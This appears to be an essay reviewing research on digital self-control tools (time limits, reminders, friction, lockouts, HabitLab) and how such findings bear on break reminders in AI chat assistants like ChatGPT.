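# How AI assistants should limit their own use: evidence from self-control tools and habit research

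## Self-control tools, habits and limits on AI use

Digital self-control tools are apps, browser extensions and phone settings that help people regulate their use of a device, app or website. They include timers, website blockers, usage charts and pop-up reminders. Some AI assistants now limit their own use in similar ways.

An iPhone owner can set a daily time limit for an app, such as half an hour for a video app. According to Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad*, the limit resets at midnight and the owner can delete it at any time. When the time runs out, a notice covers the screen, but the owner can tap "Ignore Limit" and keep watching. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions. The reminder is a box with the question "is this a good time for a break?", and one of its buttons reads "Keep chatting".

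An assistant that limits its own use may fail in the same way as a phone's timer, since both interrupt people with a message they can dismiss. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), which presents an AI assistant for keeping people on their stated task, criticizes existing tools for applying fixed rules to whole apps or websites, whatever the user is doing there, and for showing pop-ups so unrelated to the moment that users ignore them. A chatbot has the text of the conversation, so it could in principle treat an hour of language practice differently from an hour of aimless chat. However, a chatbot's break reminder comes from the company that sells the chatbot, whereas a website blocker usually comes from someone other than the website's owner.

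Many people want to cut back on their phone use. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 9,750 American adults in May and June 2026. Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026) report in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time on their smartphone* that 53% said they spent too much time on their phone, and 45% had tried to cut back in the past 12 months. Among those who had tried, 25% called themselves extremely or very successful, 52% somewhat successful, and 23% not too or not at all successful. This means that roughly one in nine American adults had tried and felt extremely or very successful. Adults under 50 were far more likely to have tried than those aged 65 and over (58% against 23%), but success varied little with age. Respondents judged their own success, and "somewhat successful" could describe either a lasting change or one that held for only a couple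 of weeks. The figures also don't separate people who used a timer or blocker from people who relied on willpower.

### What the tools do

For *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), Lyngs, Binns and colleagues searched the Chrome, Google Play and Apple stores in August 2018 for words such as "distraction" and "addiction". They found 4,890 apps and extensions and, after screening, kept the 367 that were tools for managing one's own device use. They coded each tool's features from its store page and found four broad types. Many tools combine types, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

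| Type | Share of tools | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or removal | 74% | Shuts the user out of an app or site, or strips out its distracting parts | An extension that hides Facebook's newsfeed |
| Self-tracking | 38% | Records and displays use, or runs a timer | A chart of minutes spent in each app |
| Goal reminders | 35% | Puts the user's task or aim back on the screen | A to-do list in every new browser tab |
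| Reward or punishment | 22% | Attaches a gain or a loss to use | Forest, an app with a virtual tree whose health depends on leaving the phone alone |

The tools varied widely in how strictly they blocked distractions. Of the 367 tools, 132 could block access entirely and 23 could do so after a set amount of time, while only five made the user wait before a distracting page loaded. Fifty tools made the block harder to switch off. To do so, users of Focusly, a Chrome extension, had to type 46 arrow keys in the correct order. Some tools went further and punished users: Timewaste Timer cost them money if they spent more than an hour a day on Facebook, and Pavlok let them give themselves electric shocks for opening blacklisted sites.

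Part of this variety reflects what browser and phone makers permit. An extension can rewrite a web page, so extensions often remove a feed and leave the rest of the site unchanged. A phone app has little control over how another app looks, so it tends to block the whole app, and Apple restricted such blocking more than Google did. The review only counts features, so we can't tell from it which ones work. The tools in the stores have also changed since 2018.

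ChatGPT's break reminder fits the table fairly well. It resembles the pop-ups that appear after a set time on a distracting site, which Lyngs and colleagues classified as goal reminders. With ChatGPT, however, OpenAI decides when the message appears, not the user.

### Habitual and deliberate control

People who tap past a limit have often set it themselves. Lyngs and colleagues explain this with a dual-systems model from psychology and neuroscience, in which two kinds of process control behaviour. System 1 is fast and needs no conscious attention. It triggers well-practised responses to situations, such as taking out a phone when a notification arrives. System 2 is slow and conscious, and works from the goals a person has in mind at that moment, of which there can be only a few. Both systems add to the strength of competing actions, and the person takes the strongest one.

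In this model, the strength of System 2's control depends on the expected value of control, a rough estimate of what the effort of restraint will bring. The 2019 review illustrates this with a restaurant game in which diners pile their phones on the table and the first to take one back pays the whole bill. The bill makes restraint worth more. A diner who feels confident of holding out will try harder than one who expects to give in. The game would work much less well if the loser had to pay for a meal in ten years' time, because people discount distant outcomes. This account does not rely on the older idea that willpower is a fuel that runs out. The original experiments behind that idea failed to replicate.

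The review's example is a student who opens a laptop to write an essay but scrolls through Facebook instead. Opening the laptop may have triggered the student's habit of checking Facebook before the essay came to mind. Or the student may have remembered the essay, but the deadline was two months away and resisting Facebook brought no immediate reward. Even a student who meant to look for only a minute may have forgotten the essay because of the newsfeed.

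The types of tool act on different parts of this chain. With a block, the person still reaches for the app, but it doesn't open. A goal reminder or usage chart brings the intention back to mind, and a reward or penalty changes the value of restraint. In the opening case, the iPhone's notice reminded the person of the half-hour rule, but stopping still depended on System 2, at a moment when an unfinished video was available and the benefit of stopping was some way off. ChatGPT's reminder also relies on the user's System 2, so on this model it should be about as easy to dismiss. This is a deduction from theory, and Lyngs and colleagues concede that the theory is too general to settle the details of a design.

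In their mapping, about 73% of the tools had a feature that stops an unwanted habit from being triggered, but only 18% had one that could help a new habit form. One of these few is Timewarp, which redirects users from distracting sites such as Reddit to a work-planning site. A tool that only holds back an old habit seems unlikely to have a lasting effect after the user uninstalls it.

### Limits, friction, habit and internalisation

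A soft limit is a reminder or time limit that the user can dismiss. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) uses the iPhone notice with its "Ignore Limit" button as an example of weak enforcement, which people tolerate easily but often circumvent. A hard limit is a block or cap that the user cannot lift at that moment, or can lift only with difficulty. The paper's example is Freedom, a desktop program that blocks websites with no override. According to the paper, blocks this strong help people reach their goals but often frustrate them into abandoning the tool.

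The same feature can set a soft or a hard limit, depending on how the owner sets it up. The iPhone's "Block at End of Limit" switch appears only after the owner has set a Screen Time passcode (iDownloadBlog, *Fix Screen Time App Limits not working at all in iOS 26*). An owner who knows the passcode can get past the block in seconds, but the limit is hard if a flatmate chose the passcode and keeps it secret. *The Goldilocks level of support* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a more drastic arrangement in an iPhone app that Apple's rules kept from blocking other apps. The app generated a random password and told users to set it as the password for the account they wanted to avoid, without memorising it, and then log out. It showed the password again only on a set date. An arrangement like this, which a person makes now to restrict or penalise their own later choices, is called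 a commitment device.

Friction is a deliberate delay or extra step that still allows use. Google's Pause Point, a feature of Android 17, makes people wait ten seconds when they open a distracting app and shows them the question "Why am I here?" Google's *Reclaim your time with Pause Point* places the feature between timers that are easy to snooze and lockouts that are not always practical. Turning it off requires restarting the phone. According to *Google's new Pause Point Android 17 feature might not come to older Pixel phones* (Sriram, 2026), only Pixel 11 phones had the feature as of August 2026.

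A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action, so that the situation triggers the action with little thought. The 2019 review gives the example of a woman who wants her phone to distract her less when she is with other people. She has turned it face-down so many times that she now does it without noticing. If she then resists an urge to check it, she is using deliberate self-control. That takes effort and the habit doesn't, so it seems better for a tool to leave its users with a habit.

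Internalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold a rule as their own rather than feel it as outside pressure. Someone may at first keep their phone out of the bedroom because their partner insists on it. If they later live alone and still leave it in the kitchen because they care about their sleep, they have internalised the rule. Habit and internalisation often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone can turn their phone face down out of routine without having any view on the matter, or believe firmly in a phone-free morning and still reach for the phone on waking.

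### Less time, fewer unintended uses, better use

When people say that a self-control tool works, they may mean that it helps them spend less time on a device, stop when they want to, or get more out of the time they do spend. Studies and products often don't distinguish between these aims.

Spending less time is only part of what people want, though it is the easiest goal to measure and the one that phone timers address. Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 American YouTube users what they would like to change about their viewing and collected 817 goals. Spending less time accounted for 37% of the goals. Another 28% were about watching more of some kind of content, most often educational videos, and 23% were about watching less of some kind. The researchers estimated that the screen-time tools built into nearly every smartphone serve only about 40% of these goals.

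Unintended use is harder to detect because someone has to ask the user. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (Zheng and Choe, 2026) followed 37 Android users for at least two weeks. An app interrupted them during phone use, asked them to rate from 1 to 10 whether they should stop or continue, and then logged how long they continued. Across 5,772 reports, participants continued for more than five minutes in 51.4% of cases and leaned towards stopping in 28.3%. They leaned towards stopping but still continued for more than five minutes in only 14.9% of cases.

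Those figures imply that users did not lean towards stopping in about seven out of ten of the longer stretches, so a rule based on minutes would mostly have interrupted use that people endorsed. A rule based only on intention would do little better, because in nearly half of the cases where people leaned towards stopping, they stopped within five minutes unaided. Zheng and Choe warn that an interruption in either situation can provoke reactance, the motivation to regain a freedom that seems threatened. They acknowledge that their cut-offs are arbitrary, and everyone in the sample already wanted to reduce excessive phone use. Still, the correlation between wanting to continue and actually continuing was only 0.07, so it is hard to treat time as a stand-in for intention.

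Better use depends on what people spend the time on. In the 1,529 store reviews that Lyngs and colleagues analysed for the 2022 study, 212 praised a tool for helping the user focus on a particular task, while 51 praised one for cutting the user's time. One reviewer was annoyed by a message from Moment, a tracking app, that seemed to pass judgement on 54 minutes of phone use in a day. The reviewer had set no target and had been reading a book. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* that total time is a poor guide to whether phone use was worthwhile, because the same phone can serve for work, conversation and entertainment within minutes. For two weeks they had 25 college students estimate their phone use each day and compare the estimate with the phone's own record. In interviews, the students said they had noticed patterns and used their phones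 more intentionally, but a study this small can only suggest that reflection helps.

Time is an even worse guide with an AI assistant. A student who has a chatbot write an entire essay may finish in five minutes, while one who argues with it over every paragraph may take two hours and learn far more. A time cap would stop only the second student. OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In the same post, it says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who opens ChatGPT for a minute before every small decision would look like a success by both measures, but might want to cut back.

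## Reminders and time limits that users can dismiss

With a soft limit, the user sets a threshold, the software tracks use and shows a prompt when the threshold is reached, and the user decides whether to stop. People usually set the threshold at a calm moment, but they are in the middle of a video or a game when they have to decide whether to stop.

Hiniker, Hong and colleagues (2016) tested MyTime, an Android app with time limits that users could dismiss. New users selected the apps that sometimes distracted them and set one daily limit for all of those apps together. MyTime then timed their use of these apps in the background. While one of the chosen apps was open, users could pull down a bar at the top of the screen to see how much of their daily limit they had used. At the limit, a box appeared with the words "Time's up!" One button closed the app, and another, "I need a few more minutes",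 let the user choose an extension. Users could also dismiss the box without choosing either, but it then came back every five minutes, or more often if their daily limit was under 50 minutes.

Users may set their limits too high to affect their use. *Digital overload warnings* (Prasad and Quinones, 2020) surveyed undergraduates at Skidmore College in New York State. Of the 228 iPhone owners surveyed, 206 knew about Screen Time but only 37 used it. Among the 34 who had limited their social media use, the median limit was two hours a day and the mean was 4.5 hours. One student was pleased to have set limits so high that there was little chance of getting near them. Students with a social media limit of two hours or less were more likely to feel bad when the warning came, which gives people a reason to set a high limit.

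An accurate count of the minutes spent in an app doesn't show whether the time was well spent. MyTime treated every minute in an app alike, and 39% of its users monitored Chrome, a browser people can use to pay bills or read gossip. More than half of users (59%) monitored at least one app that they considered a good use of their time, so a warning could interrupt something they valued.

The prompt appears when the time runs out, whatever the user is doing. One Skidmore student sometimes resented having used up the day's time early in the morning.

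Even if the count is right and the prompt appears on time, people may ignore it from the first day, obey it for a week or two and then grow used to it, or treat the limit as an allowance and feel free to use it all. It matters which of these is happening, because a more insistent prompt might help someone who ignores the current one but would not help someone who treats the limit as an allowance, who has already used the extra minutes by the time the prompt appears.

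### Ignored warnings

Hiniker and colleagues gave MyTime to 23 Android users aged 25 to 60 across the United States. For the first week, MyTime only recorded their phone use. In the second week, the researchers switched on its features, and it showed the "Time's up!" box 370 times. Users dismissed the box 64% of the time, asked for an extension 30% of the time and closed the app they were using 6% of the time, which is about 22 exits, or roughly one per person that week. The median extension was 15 minutes and the most common was one minute, but one was for 490 minutes, or more than eight hours.

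Even so, total phone use fell by 33 minutes a day, or 11%. Time on the apps people considered a waste of time fell by 24 minutes a day, or 21%, while time on the monitored apps they considered a good use of their time did not change significantly.

The way the researchers counted dismissals may partly explain how use fell by a fifth when people obeyed so few of the warnings. The box kept coming back after a dismissal, so one long session could produce several dismissals but only one exit. Pressing the phone's home button also counted as a dismissal, although on an Android phone it normally takes the user out of the app. MyTime also let users check their time before they reached the limit and prompted them each day to name one thing they wanted to accomplish. Any of these features, including the warning, could have reduced use, and the study can't separate their effects.

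The MyTime study also had no comparison group, so some of the fall in use may have come from other differences between the two weeks. The researchers added 78 apps to the "waste of time" category that participants had not put in either category, so the category doesn't reflect only the participants' own judgments. Participants earned $45 for keeping MyTime running, whether or not they attended to it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one week and people who were paid to keep the app.

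After a warning, people were more likely to close a social media app than a game or any other kind of app. When they were using an app they valued, they were more likely to ask for extra time and less likely to dismiss the box. The daily question also seemed to help. If a user had answered it, the box repeated the answer, such as "Less Instagram usage!" or "Make cashew cheese", after the words "Try this instead". Users who saw their own answer were more likely to leave the app. But half of the users never answered the question, and those who did may have been more determined to begin with.

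Prasad and Quinones asked the Screen Time users at Skidmore what they did after a warning. Of the 30 whose answers they report, three rarely went back to the app, 13 sometimes did, ten often did and four always did. Most of the feelings students reported about the warning were negative, including shame, stress and resentment, but some students were grateful. One was "vaguely resentful" when the app locked but glad that the choice had been mostly taken away. These are the recollections of a few students at one college, and people who feel ashamed of going back may understate how often they do it.

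Larger studies with phone records also found that people mostly broke their limits. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes four experiments with young adults by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada. In the first three, the researchers told some participants to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. Participants averaged nearly three hours a day at the start. Of the 346 people with a limit who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. In the fourth, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of the people with that limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two met it every day.

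A researcher asked people to keep to these limits, and the request had some effect, although Howard said there was no reason to expect such a request to work on young adults who aren't especially motivated to change. In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reports that people with a limit in the first three experiments cut their use by roughly 12 to 29 minutes a day. So people can break a limit nearly every day and still use an app a little less, much as MyTime's users did. In the fourth experiment, the reduction was too small to distinguish from the control group's.

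### Prompts that become familiar

MyTime's features ran for only one week, so the study can't show how people respond after seeing the same box many times. Before building the app, Hiniker and colleagues showed eight possible designs to 232 people. One of the most common complaints was that people would quickly get used to a feature and it would stop working. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated signal habituation.

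A study from KAIST, a South Korean university, followed people for long enough to look for it, though its prompts were about sitting, not screen time. *Understanding Disengagement in AI-based Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions* (Lee and Park, 2025) describes a phone app that sounded an alarm after 50 minutes of inactivity and asked the user to walk at least 100 steps within ten minutes. Each completed walk earned points worth about ten US cents. The researchers chose 54 students who said they wanted to change their behaviour, and let them pick the hours in which alarms could sound.

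The students completed the walk after 53% of alarms in the first week and 22% by the eighth. The number of times they opened the app each day also fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

Lee and Park divide the response to a prompt into noticing it, deciding to act and acting. In their model, habituation affects the first stage, when the alarm becomes so familiar that people no longer notice it. Interviews with 30 of the students suggest that this was only one reason for the decline. Students said they had grown bored with the alarms and stopped responding to them, but they also complained that alarms broke their concentration, that the app misjudged their activity and that the rewards were too small. The app's records don't distinguish people who no longer notice the alarm from people who notice it and stay seated, though a new sound or message would probably help only the first group.

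Completed walks and use of the app both fell most among students who had low self-control and were easily bored. Students with high self-control who were seldom bored partly recovered later in the study. If time limits follow the same pattern, the prompts will lose their effect fastest on the people who most need help with stopping.

Probably little of the decline came from students who no longer needed the alarm because they had learned to get up without it, which Lee and Park call "happy abandonment". A student who gets up regularly sets off fewer alarms but has no more reason to ignore the ones that do sound. The students' enjoyment and motivation also declined, most steeply among those with low self-control who were easily bored. Even students who obeyed every alarm might have learned to wait for it rather than notice that they had been sitting for an hour.

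The 22% figure is not a reliable forecast for screen-time warnings. The study had no control group, so exams or timetable changes during the eight weeks could have affected the result. The tasks also differ, because the KAIST app paid people to start a short walk, whereas complying with a time limit means stopping something enjoyable, usually for no pay. I suspect compliance with time limits starts lower, but the study doesn't show how fast it would then fall.

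Some students came back to the prompts after ignoring them. They mentioned rewards they could see building up, alarms that coincided with a natural break, and a phone display that made them think about how long they had been sitting. Lee and Park recommend varying the prompts, giving users more control over timing, and using language models to write personal messages. Better timing addresses a complaint the students made. New wording might keep people reading the prompts for longer, but it doesn't give a student who would rather stay seated a new reason to get up.

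### Limits that people treat as an allowance

A limit can also increase use. In early research by the marketing researchers Jackie Silverman, Shalena Srna and Jordan Etkin, people with an optional time limit spent more time online than people without one (Medical Xpress, *Want to spend less time online?*, 2021). The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi gives a fuller account of their 2023 preprint, which covered ten experiments. Their working paper *Can Time Limits Increase Time Spent?* (2024) covers eleven.

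Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes an experiment in which nearly 300 adults used TikTok on their own phones for two days. The researchers then told all of them to set a daily limit with TikTok's own tool and use the app for two more days. They took the usage times from the phones' records. The lowest available limit was 40 minutes, and only the 29% who chose it benefited from their limit. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, chosen by 45%, though most of them had been spending far less time than that on the app.

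Everyone in this experiment set a limit, so there was no comparison group to show how TikTok use would have changed without one. Someone who has just started using the app for a study might well watch more on the third day than on the first, even without a limit.

The other experiments, with more than 3,000 adults in total, dealt with this problem by randomly choosing which participants would set a limit. Each participant had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest or playing a game, and something dull that paid, such as typing out text. Those chosen to set a limit decided how long they could spend on the fun activity before a reminder appeared. The options ran from 15 seconds to the full length of the task, which amounted to no limit.

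In nearly all of these experiments, limits did not reduce the time people spent on the fun activity, and in most cases they increased it. The result was similar whether the options went up in steps of 15 seconds or a minute, and whether the researchers suggested a limit or imposed one. People spent the extra time on Pinterest even though they could have earned money by typing instead.

The researchers attribute this to budgeting. When people set aside an amount for something, they feel free to spend it. Someone who usually watches TikTok for 35 minutes might have felt that was enough, but after setting a one-hour limit, they can watch for another 25 minutes without feeling that they're overdoing it. *Do Online Time Limits Limit Time Online?*, a summary from the Marketing Science Institute, describes this as "permission" to spend time up to the limit.

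Two of the experiments tested the explanation. In one, the researchers asked participants how much time they had felt free to spend on Pinterest, and the answers partly accounted for the extra time. In the other, people viewed additional time on Pinterest more favourably when it fell below a limit they had set than when they had no limit. The paper's later title is "Time Limits as Reference Points" (Silverman's CV, 2025). A reference point is the level people use to judge whether an amount is a little or a lot.

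If this is right, a limit should work when it is lower than the time a person would have spent anyway, because it leaves no extra time to use up. The researchers found this in the laboratory tasks, where people who picked the lowest option spent less time on the fun activity. Those people might have been the most determined to get on with the typing, so in a final experiment the researchers randomly assigned participants to choose a low limit of 10 to 40 seconds, a high limit of three to four minutes, or no limit. The low-limit group spent less time on the fun activity than the group with no limit.

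Participants were poor judges of how the limits affected them. In one experiment, 51% believed that their limit had reduced the time they spent, 40% thought it had made no difference, and only 8% correctly said that it had increased their time. People who don't realize that a limit has increased their use have no reason to lower it. These misjudgments also cast some doubt on evidence that relies on people's own assessments, including those of the Skidmore students who said that Screen Time had helped them.

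I find the budgeting explanation convincing for short tasks but less so for daily life. A participant with five minutes to fill has no long-standing wish to use Pinterest less, and three minutes out of five is a strange limit. Nesi reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The paper was still under revision for the *Journal of Marketing* in September 2025, according to Silverman's CV.

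The field studies fit the explanation reasonably well, though none of them tested it. The Carleton participants usually spent three hours and were given a limit of 30 minutes, so they had no spare time to budget, and their use fell slightly in the first three experiments. Most MyTime users wanted to cut down, and the warning kept returning after they dismissed it.

The explanation is a problem for any product that gives everyone the same threshold. In March 2023, TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18 (Connecticut Public, 2023). That limit is low for a teenager who watches for three hours a day, but it leaves 20 minutes to spare for one who watches for 40 minutes. Nesi thinks the limit is likely to backfire with these lighter users. An average across all teenagers could hide the different effects on the two groups.

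People's response to a limit may also depend on who offers it. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes research by Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan on TikTok's own break reminders and daily limits. Users who were less sceptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and stayed longer. The researchers think these users saw the company as more authentic because it offered to help them cut down. More sceptical users largely ignored the reminders. Unlike budgeting, this effect depends on trust in the company and doesn't require a set number of minutes, so it could also apply to ChatGPT's break reminder.

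There is also good evidence that optional time limits can reduce use. The Hamilton Project (2026), a policy research group, describes an experiment in which researchers offered some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their social media apps. Of those participants, 89% used it, and the group with the tool used social media significantly and persistently less than the control group. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the tool. However, they usually could not override a limit immediately, so the experiment provides little evidence about limits that users can dismiss with a single tap.

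## Blocks, lockouts and delays

Users can get past a warning with one tap. Stronger tools make it harder to carry on. They range from a short delay, through a lockout task such as typing out a row of digits, to a timed lockout of minutes or hours and a block with no override, like Freedom's.

Delays and tasks influence the user's decision but leave it with them. A few seconds may give someone time to remember why they picked up the phone, and a tedious task makes a quick look at Instagram seem less worthwhile. A block, once started, works however tempted the person is, but it depends on their earlier decisions to set the limit low enough, leave no way round it and keep the tool installed. People who find a block too harsh can reverse any of these decisions, so a tool that works very well while it runs may still have little effect over a year.

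### Delays and tasks before an app opens

The phone app one sec adds a pause before apps chosen by the user open. When the user taps Instagram, for example, one sec shows a short breathing exercise and then how often they have recently tried to open Instagram. They can then continue or turn back. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) analysed six weeks of records from 280 users. The users turned back in 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app, and they made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first.

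The fall in attempts suggests that people were reaching for the apps less, not just stopping at the pause. However, the baseline was the users' own first week. People tend to install such an app when their phone use is bothering them most, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

Grüning and colleagues also tested the parts of the pause separately in an online experiment with 500 people. The option to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about their choice did not.

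*LocknType* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) measured how much effort it takes to deter people from using an app. The researchers recruited 40 Android users through an online university community, all of whom were considering cutting down or ready to do so. After a week of ordinary use, the researchers locked an average of nine browser, social media and entertainment apps on each phone. They left out messaging and email because people in a pilot study were frustrated at having to type digits before they could answer someone.

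For the next two weeks, participants who tried to open a locked app saw a screen with an OK button. Sometimes they only had to press it, and sometimes they had to copy 10 or 30 digits first. The difficulty varied at random but stayed the same for an hour at a time, because some pilot participants had kept reopening an app until they got an easier task.

| Task | Average time to complete | Attempts abandoned |
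|---|---|---|
| Press OK | 1.9 seconds | 13.1% |
| Type 10 digits | 7.2 seconds | 27.4% |
| Type 30 digits | 17 seconds | 47.5% |

Even having to press a single button deterred people about one time in eight. Participants typed the 30 digits correctly on the first try only 45% of the time.

Participants opened the locked apps about half as often as in the first week, but they spent only 8% less time in them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average visit to a locked app grew from 84 to 158 seconds. Kim and colleagues think that people bundled many short visits into fewer long ones. The typing task may also have deterred short visits, since few people will type for 17 seconds to look at something for ten. LocknType would therefore suit someone who wants to stop glancing at their phone during a lecture better than someone who wants to spend less time on it in the evenings.

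In interviews, participants described weighing the task against what they wanted from the app. One gave up on a game because it was not worth typing 30 digits in a ten-minute break. Another, watching television with their mother, wanted to look up a celebrity's age but mistyped the digits and did not try again. Another would type all 30 when feeling low, for the comfort of social media. The digits were much less of an obstacle to people with nothing else to do. "All I got is time," one said. Any task that works by wasting time has this weakness, because it deters people least when they have hours to spare.

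What people type may matter as well as how much. In *Typeout* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), 54 people typed a self-affirming statement before they used an app. Over ten weeks, this reduced both how often they opened the apps and how long they used them by more than 25%. Typing the statement worked better than only reading it or typing meaningless text. The weak result for reading alone agrees with the one sec experiment, in which the message didn't help.

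### Lockouts of increasing length

Jaejeung Kim, who led the LocknType study, also led *GoalKeeper* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2019), which compared lockouts with warnings. The study analysed four weeks of phone records from 36 people who considered themselves excessive smartphone users. After a week of ordinary use, participants tried three versions of an Android app for a week each, in varying order. On Mondays they set a daily limit on total phone use, which they could change only once that week.

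None of the three versions restricted the phone until the user reached the limit. One then showed a warning and repeated it after every further 15 minutes of use. Another locked the phone for one minute and then allowed 15 minutes of use. If the user carried on, the next lockouts lasted 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, again with 15 minutes of use after each. Getting one more hour of use therefore meant waiting through 51 minutes of lockouts. The strictest version locked the phone until midnight, except for calls and contacts.

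Phone use fell further as the lock became stricter. With the warning, participants used their phones 32 minutes less per weekday than in the first week, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both lockouts significantly reduced use on weekdays and at weekends. Participants' reported focus on their daily work did not differ significantly between versions, so using their phones less did not clearly help them concentrate.

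The locks also affected the limits that people set. Half of the participants said the lock was their main consideration. They chose looser limits when the phone would lock until midnight than when they would face only a warning, and one added an hour to be safe. Later in the week, 15 of the 36 participants raised their limit under the growing lockouts and 20 did so under the midnight lock. Some had good reasons. One was using the phone to navigate home from an unfamiliar shopping centre when it locked. Another was watching sport when a lockout began, and extended the limit by three hours.

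Use still fell most under the midnight lock, so the looser limits did not cancel out its effect. But the researchers had also excluded four people who found a way round the lockouts. In ordinary life these people would count as failures of the lock, so excluding them probably makes the locks look somewhat better than they are.

Participants found the lockouts more frustrating than the warning. Some of this may have been reactance, even though they had set the limits themselves. Yet when Kim and colleagues asked participants to rank the versions, they put the growing lockouts first, the warning second and the midnight lock last. People who want to cut down seem willing to accept quite a lot of enforcement if they can still use the phone in an emergency or finish what they are doing. However, the participants had agreed to use each version for a week and received about $45 for taking part.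 Outside the study, they could have uninstalled the midnight lock after the first bad evening.

### Stricter tools and the people who give them up

HabitLab, a browser extension from Stanford University, provides better evidence of what people do when they are free to leave, because its users found it themselves and were not paid. They chose websites they wanted to spend less time on, and HabitLab added an obstacle when they visited one. It might show a clock at the top of the page, hide the news feed or close the tab after a countdown.

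Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, had three experienced users rate each obstacle as easy, medium or hard. The researchers then compared Facebook visits by 14,834 people. HabitLab randomly chose an obstacle, or none, for each visit. The median visit lasted 199 seconds with no obstacle, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one, about a third less than with none.

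Most users wanted some kind of obstacle when they installed HabitLab, usually an easy one, but few kept choosing one. From time to time, when they opened a site they had selected, the extension asked how difficult the obstacle should be on that visit. Among the 1,240 people who answered at least 200 times, 73% chose no obstacle on the 200th occasion, although they still had the extension installed.

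Even so, they didn't seem to think they had given up. In another experiment, 644 users could also choose whether HabitLab should ask again at the next visit or wait an hour, a day or a week. Users most often chose to have no obstacle on the current visit and to be asked again on the next one. Once people had settled into choosing no obstacle, they rarely went back to choosing one.

Kovacs and colleagues compare this to a dieter who breaks the diet "just this once". People get to enjoy Facebook now and still think of themselves as cutting down. Some users may instead have valued the question as a reminder, but visits were no shorter when it appeared.

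The timing of the question probably made the drift look worse. HabitLab asked people how hard to make a Facebook visit just as they were opening Facebook, and the median answer took 1.55 seconds. The same people might have chosen differently if asked on a Sunday evening about the week ahead, and the researchers suggest asking about future visits for this reason. On the other hand, the 73% figure leaves out people who uninstalled HabitLab before answering 200 times.

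Too many questions also drove people away. The researchers randomly varied how often HabitLab asked about difficulty, and users who saw the question on a quarter of their visits left at a 22% lower rate than those who saw it every time.

In *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) describe an earlier experiment on whether varying the obstacles keeps them effective. They followed 217 new users who alternated between seeing the same obstacle on every visit and seeing a randomly chosen one. The fixed obstacle quickly lost its effect, and time on the site rose by about 25% for each extra day that people had seen it. With changing obstacles, people spent an estimated 96 seconds a day on a site, 34% less than the 146 seconds they spent with a fixed one.

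But after a week, 39% of the people who started with changing obstacles still had HabitLab, compared with 68% of those who started with a fixed one. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in dropout might explain the 34% difference. If the changes drove away the people HabitLab wasn't helping, the average among those who stayed would improve without anyone changing their behaviour.

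The dropouts also matter when choosing which design to offer. If people who uninstall HabitLab save no time, the changing obstacles would save more time overall only if each remaining user saved over about 1.7 times as much, because 39 users out of 100 remained instead of 68. The experiment had no group without obstacles, so it can't show whether they did.

Much of this attrition seems to have come from confusion, which is easier to fix than annoyance. In a further experiment, 93 new users all saw changing obstacles, and some also saw a short notice explaining each new obstacle when it first appeared. After a week, 79% of those who saw the notices still had HabitLab, compared with 44% of the others. The notices had no significant effect on time spent on the sites.

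People leave self-control tools because they seem ineffective as well as because they are too strict. Of the people who ticked a reason for uninstalling HabitLab, 36% said that the obstacles were annoying and 33% that HabitLab didn't feel effective. One person complained that the obstacles were too easy to click around. The Facebook obstacles that only displayed the time spent drove away the fewest users, but they were also among the least effective. A designer who wants to keep as many users as possible would therefore choose features that do little to help those users.

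Most studies of self-control tools would miss this kind of drift. Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, reviewed 62 papers and found that researchers nearly always tested tools in short experiments without features such as control groups and follow-up. Someone who would have given up in the second week counts as a success in a one-week study.

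### Whether the saved time goes elsewhere

A person who can't open Facebook may open Instagram instead. When participants in the LocknType study gave up on opening a locked app, they went to an app without a lock in half of the cases, tried another locked app in about a quarter, and turned the phone off in the rest. Participants' time in apps without locks rose by 32% compared with the first week, but their total phone time did not change significantly.

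Some of the new use was harmless or even useful. More than half of the unlocked apps that people turned to were for communication. Several participants said that the lock had reminded them to do something important, such as schedule a meeting. But about a tenth of the apps were browsers, social media or entertainment apps that the researchers would have locked if they had known about them. Some participants had downloaded these apps after the first week.

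In *Conservation of Procrastination* (2019), HabitLab researchers Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues tested the question with far more people: 1,790 users of the browser extension and 782 users of a new Android version. For each site or app a user wanted to cut down on, HabitLab randomly chose each week whether an obstacle would appear at every visit or at only a fifth of them. If people simply moved their time, more obstacles on Facebook should have led to more time elsewhere.

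In the browser, by contrast, people spent about 8% less time on a site during the weeks when obstacles appeared at every visit. Time on sites they had not asked HabitLab to limit also fell, from an estimated 61 minutes a day when no visits had obstacles to 52 when all of them did. The researchers think this is because Facebook, Reddit and Twitter are full of links, so someone who spends less time there comes across fewer articles to read.

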